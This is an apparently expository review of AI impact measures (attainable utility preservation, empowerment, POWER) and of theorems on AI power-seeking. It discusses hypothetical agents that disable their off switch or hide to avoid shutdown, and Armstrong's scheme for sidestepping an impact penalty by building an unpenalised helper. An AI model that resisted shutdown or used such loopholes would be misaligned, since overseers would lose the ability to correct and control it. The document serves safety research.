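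The contrast between states and goals is also less sharp than the essay implies. Turner proved that in a finite, deterministic environment, the optimal values for all possible reward functions contain the same information as a complete map of the environment. The map can be recovered using one goal for each state, which gives one point per step spent in that target state. If an agent's optimal value for a goal is exactly γ times what it would be in the target state, the target is one step away. Repeating this for every pair of different states reveals all the connections between them. Neither the map nor the optimal values can be used to tell which goal belongs to the person whose vase is on the table.

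### One place and two applicants

The formula gives one number for each agent, and these numbers often have opposite signs. Suppose two applicants each have a 50% chance of getting the last place on a doctoral programme, and the place is worth 20 points to either of them. Each expects to gain 10 points. When the decision arrives, its impact is +10 on the successful applicant and −10 on the other.

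The university's decision has no single impact value in this theory. Adding the two numbers gives 0, adding their sizes gives 20, and counting only losses gives 10. If an AI had helped the winner write a better application, a penalty based only on the winner's prospects would miss the harm to the rival. A penalty on any loss to anyone would stop the AI from helping with applications at all. Even if the designer knows both applicants' goals perfectly, she has to choose whose prospects count and how to combine them.

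The agent whose prospects count can be the robot itself rather than a person. On AXRP, Filan observed that a broken vase seems bad because its owner, not the robot, loses the ability to put it on her table, and asked why Turner's training penalty measures the robot's abilities instead. Turner said convenience was a big part of the reason. Designers know which actions a robot can take, but a person's possible actions are hard to specify, and he didn't know how to solve the problems this raises. He thought there was a limit to how much people could lose if the robot stayed able to do the right thing and they could still correct it. But he acknowledged that a robot's abilities can differ from its owner's. For example, it might be able to drink more coffee per minute than she can.

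## An AI that tracks its own abilities: attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, is a training penalty that measures a robot's abilities instead of its owner's. Turner proposed it in 2018 and hoped it would be value-agnostic, needing neither an account of human preferences nor a list of effects to avoid. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gave it a form that a small learning agent could use.

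"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" treats reward design as a repeated game. The designers write a reward function, the robot optimises it, and the designers correct whatever went wrong. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, the designers lose an afternoon. If it breaks an expensive machine, fixing the reward doesn't help much, because the corrected robot has no machine to work with. The robot should therefore stay able to score well on the correct reward, which nobody has written down yet. AUP tries to achieve this by keeping the robot able to score well on other rewards, in the hope that these abilities are correlated.

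### The penalty

The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the AI can expect to score on auxiliary goal i if it takes action a now and then pursues only that goal. "No-op" means doing nothing for one step. The AI doesn't actually pursue the auxiliary goals. It only keeps track of how well it could do by them. The training reward is then

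R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

R is the reward for the task, and scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, no-op). The weight λ corresponds to μ in the general formula, and Turner and colleagues interpret it loosely as the designer's suspicion that R is wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has to deliver a parcel and has two auxiliary goals. If it does nothing, it could score 4 on one and 6 on the other, so the scale is 10. With λ at 0.67, its options are:

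| Action | Task reward | Auxiliary values | Scaled penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 4 and 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the long way round | 0.9 | 4 and 6 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Take a short cut and wreck a shelf | 1 | 1 and 6 | 3/10 | 0.80 |
| Take a short cut and pick up the master key | 1 | 9 and 11 | 10/10 | 0.33 |

The robot takes the long way round, although nobody told it that shelves or keys matter.

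Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty the same if the designer multiplies both auxiliary goals by ten. But the relative scale of the goals still affects the penalty, as it did for Armstrong and Levinstein's. Multiplying only the first goal by ten raises the penalty for wrecking the shelf from 0.3 to 30/46, or 0.65, while multiplying only the second lowers it to 3/64, or 0.05.

Turner's 2018 version avoided choosing goals by including every utility function that a computer could calculate from the AI's observations. Each extra bit in a goal's program halved its weight, so simpler goals counted for more. The formula added up the changes in the AI's ability to achieve each goal instead of taking the largest change, so a few odd goals couldn't give every action the maximum penalty, as they could with Armstrong and Levinstein's set of utility functions. This is about as neutral towards human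 values as a list of goals can be. But nobody could compute the formula, and the weights depend on the programming language, because it affects how long each program is.

That version also used a different scale, which compared each action's impact with that of a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip. The AI had a budget of a set number of paperclips' worth of impact. The designers would start with a small budget and raise it until the AI became useful. Turner saw no value-free way to find the lowest budget that was both workable and safe.

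### Why gains count

There is reason to penalise the robot for picking up the key, even though designers would be glad if it became better at what they want, because they also have to be able to correct it. A robot that expects its operators to switch it off could hide in the factory and go on pursuing its goals. A penalty on losses alone would let it hide without penalty, much as it let Krakovna's agents disable their off switch. AUP penalises hiding heavily because hiding makes the robot better able to achieve almost every goal.

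Looking only one step ahead can understate the change an action causes. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a point for every step the robot stays on, the discount factor is 0.996, and the operators will switch the robot off unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it disables the switch now, it can expect 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so it can expect 249. The penalty is only 1, although being switched off would lose the robot nearly 250 points. Turner and colleagues solve this by having the robot simulate several further steps of inaction after each option, continuing past the moment of shutdown. The simulation requires a model of what will happen.

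### Five small rooms and thirty random goals

The researchers tested AUP in five gridworlds, some of which resemble the rooms used for relative reachability. The robot usually earned 1 point for reaching its goal, and the researchers subtracted 2 points, which the robot couldn't see, if it had the side effect they were worried about. By default the robot had 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state of the room a random score between 0 and 1.

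| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, losses only | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedging a crate in a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a pacing human | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling the off switch | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to break | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a human | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

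The AUP agent in the last column had a perfect model and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared only single steps.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem for measuring impact by goals rather than states. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it counted gains as well as losses and used the stepwise baseline.

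More surprisingly, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects in the crate room. A random list of scores almost never encodes the goal "don't wedge the crate", so if abilities were unrelated, the researchers would have needed a vast number of goals to find one that protected the crate. They concluded that abilities are related. A robot that wedges the crate loses access to many states, and for almost any random goal, some of those states would have had high scores.

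According to Turner, the content of the goals hardly matters because they all measure the robot's power. Similarly, we could check whether a stranger had become richer by asking how many holidays, or pianos, or bicycles they could now afford, and any of these questions would give roughly the same answer.

The experiment shows that a penalty can prevent damage without any information about human preferences. But none of the five tests included a permanent side effect that nobody minds, such as painting a vase a different colour, so they don't show whether a penalty based on random goals can separate harmless changes from damage people mind. As Krakovna argued, if the random goals are defined over a detailed description of the room, the penalty may apply to repainting the vase as well.

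### Fragile green patterns

The small rooms had only dozens of states, while SafeLife, a test suite based on Conway's Game of Life, has billions. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, and disturbing a few cells can set off changes across the board. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) described AUP as promising but in need of further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments.

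In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned points for building grey patterns on marked squares or for removing red cells. The boards also contained fragile green patterns, which did not affect the reward. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have developed without the agent. Disturbing one pattern added about 4 to the score.

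Because there were too many states to give each one a random score, the researchers had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each picture of the board into a single number. The agent's only auxiliary goal was to make this number high. It spent a million steps learning how well it could do this. It then spent 3.9 million steps learning the task with the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

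| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | Higher | 28% of the level without a penalty |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build among more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Build while yellow cells appear at random | 111% of the level without a penalty | 39% |

An agent with a simpler penalty, applied to every difference from the starting board, protected the green cells better than AUP did in the second and third tasks. Nothing on those boards changed by itself, so keeping the board close to its starting state was a good way to avoid damage. But the agent earned less reward, and in the last task, where the board kept changing, it usually earned none.

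One auxiliary goal worked well in SafeLife, but four or eight did worse. This surprised Turner and colleagues, because more goals had reduced side effects in the small rooms. They suspected that destroying a pattern lowers an agent's prospects on so many goals that almost any one of them is enough to detect the damage. This fits Turner's explanation about power, but it doesn't explain why extra goals made things worse. If each goal is a rough measurement of power, several should give a steadier measurement than one. Perhaps the networks estimated some of the values badly, in which case the result reflects the training more than the idea.

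The results also depended on how the researchers generated the goal. When they replaced the compressed picture with a random weighting of the image, side effects fell by 48% in the last task but only slightly, if at all, in the others. The compressed picture contains no human preference, but it depends on what appears on the screen, which includes a green pattern but would not include a harm that leaves no visible trace.

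The researchers chose the training settings on the first task and then used them for the others, which is a harder test than adjusting the penalty for each task. The agent became more cautious when the final λ was 0.5 and stopped moving altogether when it was higher.

Turner's later criticism of unrealistic assumptions about rewards applies here too. The finished AI may not have low impact as one of its aims.

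### The robot's options and the family's

AUP uses the AI's abilities as a stand-in for people's, and the two can come apart in both directions.

If an AI connects to the internet, it can do far more, so AUP gives it a large penalty, even though its users may hardly notice the connection. Turner replied that the connection is a big event for the AI, and that the penalty measures impact on the AI. This defends attainable utility theory, but it doesn't help a user who needs the AI to go online, for example to look up a train.

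A low penalty is more worrying when the harm to people is large. Suppose a cleaning robot that steers by laser throws out every light bulb in a house. If its auxiliary goals concern only where it can go and what it can lift, its ability to achieve them stays the same and the penalty is zero, even though the family can no longer read in the evening. If the goals were defined over camera images, the darkness would affect the penalty, but only because the robot's camera happens to need light as human eyes do.

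*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same distinction, observing that AUP protects the agent's own options. The paper proposes a constraint against harming the person in the AI's care, and this constraint takes priority over the AI's objective. It is meant to protect the right person, but someone has to define what counts as harming her.

AUP's defenders can point out that people and robots share a world, so if a robot burns down the house, neither can use the kitchen. The robot's abilities are therefore the most reliable stand-in for people's abilities in disasters that would leave almost anything in the area worse off, and the least reliable for harms that depend on having a human body or caring about a particular vase.

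### A helper with the master key

In 2018 Turner proved that an AI can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without also changing its ability to achieve at least one other. If the set includes every computable goal, any action that helps with the task should therefore carry some penalty. Turner also expected the penalty for building a powerful successor to be about as large as the penalty for the AI becoming equally powerful itself.

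Armstrong found a way around this. The robot from the earlier example has auxiliary prospects of 4 and 6. Taking the master key would raise them to 9 and 11 and incur the full penalty, so the robot builds a second robot to take the key. If the helper obeyed orders, the first robot could use it to pursue either auxiliary goal, and its prospects would still rise. It therefore programs the helper to ignore orders but, if the first robot ever starts pursuing an auxiliary goal, to help or hinder it just enough to keep its score at 4 or 6.

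The measured change is now zero. The first robot never actually pursues the auxiliary goals, so the special instruction never applies, and the helper is free to use the key for the first robot's main goal. The first robot then stands still, which has no penalty whatever the helper does, because AUP compares each action with doing nothing.

A longer list of auxiliary goals gives the helper more conditions to satisfy. Armstrong thought that an intelligent helper could often satisfy them, and that it would only have to reduce the robot's penalty, not eliminate it. The helper is more restricted when the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, because it then has to keep the robot's prospects near their original level for as long as it operates. Even then, Armstrong concluded, the helper would escape most of the limit on power. Relative reachability held up better with this baseline,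 since it is meant to keep enough states within the AI's reach, and a helper that put them out of reach would still cause a penalty.

One reader suggested that a powerful helper might change which other helpers the robot could build. That would change how well the robot could achieve every goal, so the penalty would apply again. Armstrong answered that the helper would also act to keep the penalty low, and could strengthen or weaken the robot to do so.

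Adding the helper's abilities to the penalty would require a definition of a helper. Armstrong gave the example of a robot that sets a boulder rolling towards a button. The boulder can press the button, but it makes no sense to ask how well it could achieve a different goal. The penalty could instead cover any increase in anyone's ability to achieve the AI's goal. But that could give the AI a reason to stop people from getting better at achieving that goal, since the formula wouldn't distinguish a person from a helper.

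Turner accepted the problem and called it the main open challenge in impact measurement, but he thought the formula measured the AI's power incorrectly, not that it needed human values. He seems right about Armstrong's example, which works no matter what people want. But a fix that counts the power of others has to specify whose gains are acceptable, and a designer who exempts humans is choosing who matters.

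For very capable AIs, Turner later favoured a version that penalises an AI for becoming better able to achieve its own main goal. Turner gave a 65% probability that this was better than penalising gains on other goals. A critic objected that this version couldn't prevent ordinary side effects even in principle, because a robot doesn't become more powerful by breaking a vase on its way to the door.

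### Chosen goals and human overseers' concerns

Recent work keeps AUP's comparison with inaction but relies less on random goals. Turner and colleagues had already suggested that designers could train a robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and use those three skills as auxiliary goals when giving it a more ambitious job. The robot would be careful with vases, floors and equipment without needing a separate rule for each possible accident. The idea is practical, but the designers would choose those skills because people care about vases and clean floors.

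*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes AUP one part of a larger design. A corrigible AI lets people correct it and shut it down. Nayebi gives the AI five separate scores, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that doing the task better can't make up for violating any of the other four.

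The low-impact score accounts for the AI's uncertainty about the state of the world. For each auxiliary function, it compares the average score the AI expects before and after an action. One function might give 1 point if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't. Nayebi's proofs don't depend on which auxiliary functions are chosen, so this part of the design could be neutral about values, but it ranks below three rules about how an AI should treat people.

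Every AI the first one creates must inherit all five scores. This would rule out Armstrong's helper if the designers can recognise the act of creating an AI. It wouldn't cover the boulder, and someone might tamper with the helper afterwards. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible modified AI, whether it will ever break the rules, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible. Nayebi describes AUP signals as workable for chats of about 4,000 tokens (a few thousand words) and expects AIs that use tools for hours to need richer training data.

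In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati identify three limitations of AUP: it must calculate the best possible score for every auxiliary goal, it has no principled way of setting λ, and it gives no guarantee about how often things will go wrong. They replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which rate each proposed action and can be smaller AI models. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's rating of the action differs from its rating of a cautious alternative.

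λ then changes with experience. With a target of one violation in ten steps and the step size they used in text games, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a step without one lowers it by 0.01. After one violation, nine clean steps bring λ back to where it was.

Overman and Bayati tested this on *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure in which players can lie, steal and hurt people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Without the penalty, the rate of avoidable violations was 21.5% and the average reward was 54.0. With a target of 10%, the rate fell to 10.9% and the reward to 49.0. With a target of 15%, the rate was 12.7% and the reward 55.5, so the extra caution seems to have had little effect on the reward. In a separate coding test, weaker overseers also kept a stronger agent's violations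 close to the target rate.

The overseers in the game have explicitly moral jobs, and human annotations define what counts as a violation. The method takes its absolute differences from AUP, but it now relies on human values. It also needs feedback about its mistakes to adjust λ, so it is better suited to limiting mistakes that an AI can make and learn from many times than to preventing a rare catastrophe.

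## Averaging over goals: a formal measure of power

If random goals protect a crate because they all measure the robot's power, a designer might do better to measure power directly. That would also define Turner's idea of objective impact exactly, as a change in the agent's power. The two main proposed formulas are empowerment, which measures how many different results an agent can bring about, and POWER, which averages how well the agent could achieve many different goals.

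### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one quantity that any animal or machine could usefully try to increase. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to reach other places, high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. But counting available actions would measure control poorly, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several.

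They therefore used channel capacity, a quantity from information theory. It is the most information that a sender can get through to a receiver. Here the sender is the agent's sequence of actions, and the receiver is the agent's own sensor a certain number of steps later:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

A is the sequence of actions, S is the later sensor reading, and p(a) is the probability of each sequence. The mutual information, I(A; S), is the average number of bits that S provides about A. The maximum is taken over every possible p(a), so it does not depend on the agent's actual habits or wishes.

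Suppose someone can flip a light switch up or down. If the light always follows the switch, her empowerment is 1 bit. If the light does the opposite one time in ten, her empowerment is 0.53 bits, and if someone cuts the wire, it is 0. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results she can tell apart. An asteroid that leaves her with one option out of ten lowers her empowerment from 3.32 bits to 0.

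Nobody has to rank the results as good or bad to measure empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent in the dark that can produce a flash and see it. The flash adds to the agent's empowerment whether or not the flash is useful.

But someone has to decide which results count as different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. Suppose a reader can turn the page with either hand or leave it alone. If only the visible page counts, she has two possible results and 1 bit of empowerment. If the feeling in her hands counts too, she has three results and 1.58 bits.

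Their answer is to count whatever the agent perceives. This rule is clear and doesn't refer to anyone's goals, but it leaves out anything people care about but never see. Suppose a woman sends money every month to a charity abroad and never hears what becomes of it. If a thief intercepts the payments, her empowerment stays the same.

Recent versions make these choices explicit. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the formula includes a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists a time horizon and a resolution convention among the factors that determine the result. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes between objective empowerment, which is calculated from how the environment works, and subjective empowerment, which is calculated from the agent's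 beliefs about it, so a prisoner who doesn't know that her cell is unlocked has more objective than subjective empowerment.

Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment's time horizon as arbitrary. In one of their examples, empowerment differs between odd and even numbers of steps, so it never settles on a long-run value. Empowerment can also fail to reflect control over what happens along the way. Suppose a visitor can have lunch at either of two cafés and dinner at either of two restaurants. In one town, the ferry timetable ties each café to a single restaurant, while in another she can combine them freely. In both towns, her empowerment is 1 bit at lunchtime and 1 bit in the evening, although the first town allows only two combinations of lunch and dinner and the second allows four.

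*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the whole path and letting each action depend on what has happened so far. The visitor then has 1 bit with the timetable and 2 bits without it.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues thought it better to build a measure on optimal value, which already describes how well an agent can do by a given goal. They draw reward functions from a distribution D and average the optimal value of a state over them. This average has two defects. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can't control, and it grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Their formula corrects both:

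POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E over R from D of [V_R(s) − R(s)]

V_R(s) is the optimal value of state s for the reward function R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total of later rewards into a weighted average.

Suppose a woman stands in a hallway with k doors, each leading to a room she can never leave. A random reward function gives each room an independent score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Her best plan is always to enter the highest-scoring room, where she collects that score at every later step. Her POWER is therefore the highest score, averaged over reward functions. The probability that all k scores are below some number x is xᵏ, so this average is k/(k + 1).

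With one door, her POWER is 1/2. With two it is 2/3, with three it is 3/4, and with ten it is 10/11, or about 0.91. An asteroid that cuts ten doors to one lowers her POWER from 10/11 to 1/2, a loss of about 0.41. The calculation uses the layout of the hallway and no information about what she wants.

POWER is still 1/2 when the one remaining option is being dead, because a random reward function scores being dead the same way it scores everything else, and the average score is 1/2. Only differences in POWER are informative.

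The formula limits how much an immediately reversible action can change POWER, which is a useful property for an impact measure. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, closing a door that the woman can reopen at once changes her POWER by at most 0.01.

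The average also lets gains for some goals cancel losses for others. Suppose ten different rooms replace the woman's original ten. Her POWER stays at 10/11, but her prospects change for practically every goal, by about 0.09 on average. A penalty on changes in POWER would be zero for this swap, but attainable utility preservation would penalise it because it counts changes for each goal separately.

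POWER also assumes perfect planning. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has a person choosing a winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say she has the power to win the lottery. They suggest a version that counts only the policies an agent can find. Suppose there are five end states, with scores drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once it learns how to reach three of the states, and to 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. Applying this version to people requires a model of what they know and how well they plan.

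### Agents that are easy or hard to please

The uniform distribution of scores in the hallway example is a choice. Turner and colleagues say that POWER is sensitive to the distribution, as in the case where the only goal considered is to be in one dead end. One could allow only distributions that treat every outcome alike. This would exclude the dead-end case, but many distributions would still qualify.

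Each room scores either 1 or 0. The chance of scoring 1 is 10% for agents that are hard to please and 90% for agents that are easy to please. Neither distribution favours any particular room.

| Scores | POWER with ten rooms | POWER with one room | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Hard to please | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Easy to please | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

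The asteroid counts as a loss under all three distributions. But a rule that forbids an AI from causing any loss above 0.2 protects the woman only in the first two rows.

The distribution over goals can reverse which of two situations gives more power. Tarsney (2025) proves this in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* with a choice between avoiding one outcome and promoting another. Suppose a trainee doctor will spend her career in one of four towns. Under a veto scheme, she rules out one town and has an equal chance of each of the other three. Under a favourites scheme, she names one town and has a 1/2 chance of getting it and a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

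| Scores of the four towns | POWER with a veto | POWER with a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| One town scores 0, the rest score 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One town scores 1, the rest score 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

In every row, the scores are assigned to towns at random. A veto is more useful than a favourite to a doctor who would be happy almost anywhere, and less useful to one who would be happy in only one place. With uniform scores, the two schemes happen to tie.

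Tarsney tries to assume as little as possible about goals. The distribution over goals must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no goal in advance, and give complete indifference a probability of zero. The doctor's extreme distributions rule some goals out, but distributions that meet all three conditions can come arbitrarily close to them. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of situations by power can guarantee, for every such distribution, that an agent with goals drawn from it is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower-ranked one.

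Some situations can still be ranked without choosing a particular distribution over goals. If one situation offers every prospect that another does and at least one more, it is at least as good for every goal and better for some. Tarsney suggests that staying alive usually has this advantage over death, because a living agent can often get roughly the result of being dead by doing nothing. Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, also ranks near the top for every goal. These comparisons are useful to a designer who mainly wants to detect an AI taking over the planet.

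They don't help much with smaller events. Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve trade-offs, in which each option closes off something that another leaves open. A ranking also doesn't supply the number a penalty needs, because placing ten rooms above one doesn't determine whether the loss is 0.10 or 0.55.

### Two vases and a pack of cards

POWER also depends on how the designer lists the states. Suppose the owner of a green vase can smash it, seal it in a display case forever, or paint it blue and then seal it. If the designer lists two end states, "vase" and "no vase", the owner's POWER is 2/3. If the designer replaces "vase" with "green vase" and "blue vase", the owner's POWER rises to 3/4, even though she can do exactly the same things as before.

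This is Krakovna's argument about representations applied to POWER. The choice of list affects the impact of events as well as the starting level of POWER. If someone smashes the vase, the owner's POWER falls to 1/2, a loss of 1/6 on the shorter list and 1/4 on the longer one. If an AI throws away the only pot of blue paint, the owner loses 1/12 on the longer list and nothing on the shorter one.

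A designer who knows that the owner doesn't care about the colour can give green and blue vases the same score in every reward function. That leaves only two independent scores, and POWER returns to 2/3. But when each state gets an independent score, splitting a state in two gives more weight in the average to goals that concern it.

Listing end states in as much detail as possible makes POWER almost useless for detecting confinement. A prisoner with a pack of cards can leave the pack in any of about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders. If each order is a separate end state with an independent score, her POWER is within 10⁻⁶⁷ of its maximum, so releasing her can hardly raise it.

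Empowerment works somewhat better here because it has no maximum of this kind. The pack of cards gives the prisoner about 226 bits. If release would let her take the pack to any of a thousand places, it would add about 10 bits. The gain is visible, but the formula still gives the order of the cards over twenty times as much weight as being able to leave the cell.

Hardly anyone's goals depend on the order of a pack of cards, but almost all random reward functions over such a detailed list do. Krakovna expected a similar problem with air molecules. To exclude these reward functions, a designer has to use some information about what goals are like.

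### What holds for most goals

Turner and colleagues answer the objection about distributions by proving that their results hold for "most" reward functions, not just for one favoured distribution. They define "most" by starting from any reward function and rearranging its scores.

Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states: dead, at home, or abroad. A reward function gives these states scores of 10, 5 and 0. The scores can be assigned to the states in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them, and in the other four the agent does best by surviving. These counts are the same for any three different scores. Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements the orbit of the reward function. They say a statement holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, it is true at least as often as it is false.

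The proof relies on symmetry. If the agent dies, its only future is to stay dead. If it survives, it can stay at home or go abroad. Swapping the labels "dead" and "at home" turns the single future available after death into one of those available after survival. So whenever a reward function makes death the best choice, the swap produces one that makes survival the best choice. In every orbit, survival is therefore best for at least as many reward functions as death is, and in some orbits the extra option of going abroad makes it best for more.

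This requires the futures after one action to contain a copy of the futures after the other. For agents that discount later rewards, the copy must match step by step, and Turner and colleagues admit that few environments are so regular. Their theorem for agents that care only about average reward in the very long run applies more widely. It compares only the states or loops in which an agent can remain forever, and the sets being compared must not share states with the remaining loops. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player who dies at once stays on one "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other loops. Irregular chance events can break the symmetry even in the long-run case.

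The 2021 theorems guaranteed only a weak majority, meaning at least half. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) showed that more symmetries give a stronger result. In a small example, the earlier proof had covered half of the rearrangements, but at least three-quarters favour avoiding the dead end. For Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

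This partly answers the objection. Someone may start with any reward function, or any distribution over reward functions, and the result will still hold for most of its rearrangements. But "most" counts every rearrangement equally, and Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some may be much more likely to occur than others. A company is more likely to reward a robot for delivering parcels than for lying broken in a lift shaft, even though the two reward functions may be rearrangements of each other.

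The votes also depend on the list of states. If the vase's owner can seal the vase or smash it, and the designer lists one end state for each, the vote is tied. If the designer instead lists separate states for a sealed green vase and a sealed blue one, but still only one for a smashed vase, two-thirds of the rearrangements favour sealing it. With one state for the sealed vase and nine for different arrangements of the broken pieces, nine-tenths favour smashing it. The theorem is correct in all three cases, but it counts descriptions of outcomes, which a designer has to supply.

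Most goals can favour the option with less POWER. In one of their examples, an agent can go to a place with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with a POWER of 2/3. The place with less POWER is the better choice for two-thirds of random goals, because going to the other would be a detour. POWER averages the size of the benefits, so large benefits for a few goals can outweigh small ones for many. Turner's informal idea of something that matters "whatever the goal" could mean either a high average benefit across goals or a benefit for most goals, and a designer has to choose between them.

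### From many goals to one distribution

Philosophers have mostly examined these theorems as predictions about whether AIs will seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes the claim that something would help agents achieve many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many things, for example, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it. A measure of objective impact relies only on the claim about what would help, and most of Thorstad's criticism concerns the claim about pursuit.

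The choice of distribution matters for both claims. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. Sia's scores for different outcomes have the same expected value, are equally likely to be high or low, and are independent of one another. Gallow proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. Sia tends to keep its options open only when it will have further choices to make.

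These results depend on what counts as an outcome. Suppose a travel agent sells trips to ten cities, along with a mystery trip to one of the ten. If goals concern only where the traveller ends up, no goal makes the mystery trip better than all the others, because a traveller with a favourite city can book it directly. But if an outcome includes how she got there, some goals make the mystery trip the best choice, since she might enjoy not knowing where she is going. Gallow prefers this fuller description of outcomes because real agents can care about such things, and notes that Turner and colleagues use the simpler one.

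The fuller description can make a dangerous option seem to offer more freedom. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If Sia survives, the same choice comes up again, so far more of the possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option. If Sia has random desires and can commit to a plan in advance, then, all else being equal, Sia will usually prefer to pull the trigger. An impact measure that counted each plan as a separate opportunity would have the same bias, and would count taking the gun away from someone as a serious loss of power.

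Gallow agrees that the distribution is the natural place to object. Gallow picked the most natural distribution available and, in a comment on a draft of the paper, asked critics which other one they would use. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks random goals will favour power. It is also a problem for a value-neutral measure of impact, because several distributions seem natural and they give different results.

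One way to choose between them would be to look at the goals agents actually have. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticises the theorems for "designer neutrality", because they cover every rearrangement of a reward function, while human designers use judgement to try to choose a good one. This is a strong objection to using the theorems to predict how AIs will behave. Turner and colleagues had conceded that designers supply prior information, but added that avoiding bad incentives might still be hard. For an impact measure, however, this neutrality was the whole attraction. If a designer replaces random goals with a sample of what people actually want, the measure won't depend on the order of the prisoner's cards and will reflect the locked door, but it will no longer be value-neutral.

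### Turner's reservations

Turner corrected the mathematics once and later came to doubt its relevance. An early version of the theory claimed a general relationship between seeking power and being the best choice for a random goal. *2019 Review Rewrite* withdraws this claim. The mistake concerned the choice of distribution. The relationship can fail when scores have a long tail of low values, because averaging several such scores along a route makes extreme results rarer and so lowers the chance that the route is the best one. The post also gives conditions under which the relationship holds.

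In his 2023 note, Turner calls *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* practically irrelevant to alignment, though he still describes its narrow technical claims as correct. The theorems concern policies that are optimal for a reward function. In training, rewards change how an AI behaves, but the finished AI need not be trying to get as much reward as possible, so counting reward functions is a poor guide to what trained AIs will do. Turner and Tadepalli's follow-up paper drops the assumption that agents act optimally and covers many other ways of making decisions, such as comparing only a few randomly chosen plans.

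These reservations don't undermine POWER as a definition of what an agent could achieve with the best possible plan. Turner also still thinks the theorems are informative about agents with internal goals, provided those goals concern the world as the agent represents it when planning. To apply the theorems this way, a researcher would have to find out which states the agent distinguishes.

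## Suffering and other harms that leave power unchanged

Ten minutes of torture that left no injury and no memory would leave a person able to do almost everything they could do before. This case bears on Turner's claim that an event matters to an agent to the extent that it changes how well the agent can achieve its own goals. It also bears on Turner's claim that the part of impact nearly all agents share is a change in power, which POWER measures by averaging over many goals.

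The claims about attainable utility and power are easy to confuse because both concern the ability to get what one wants. Attainable utility depends on what a particular agent wants, which can include not being in pain or nobody else being in pain. Power is averaged over a great many goals, most of which have nothing to do with pain. Someone can therefore accept both claims and hold that the torture has an enormous value impact and hardly any objective impact. Suffering is a problem for a designer who expects a neutral measure based on power to capture everything that matters, but it refutes neither claim.

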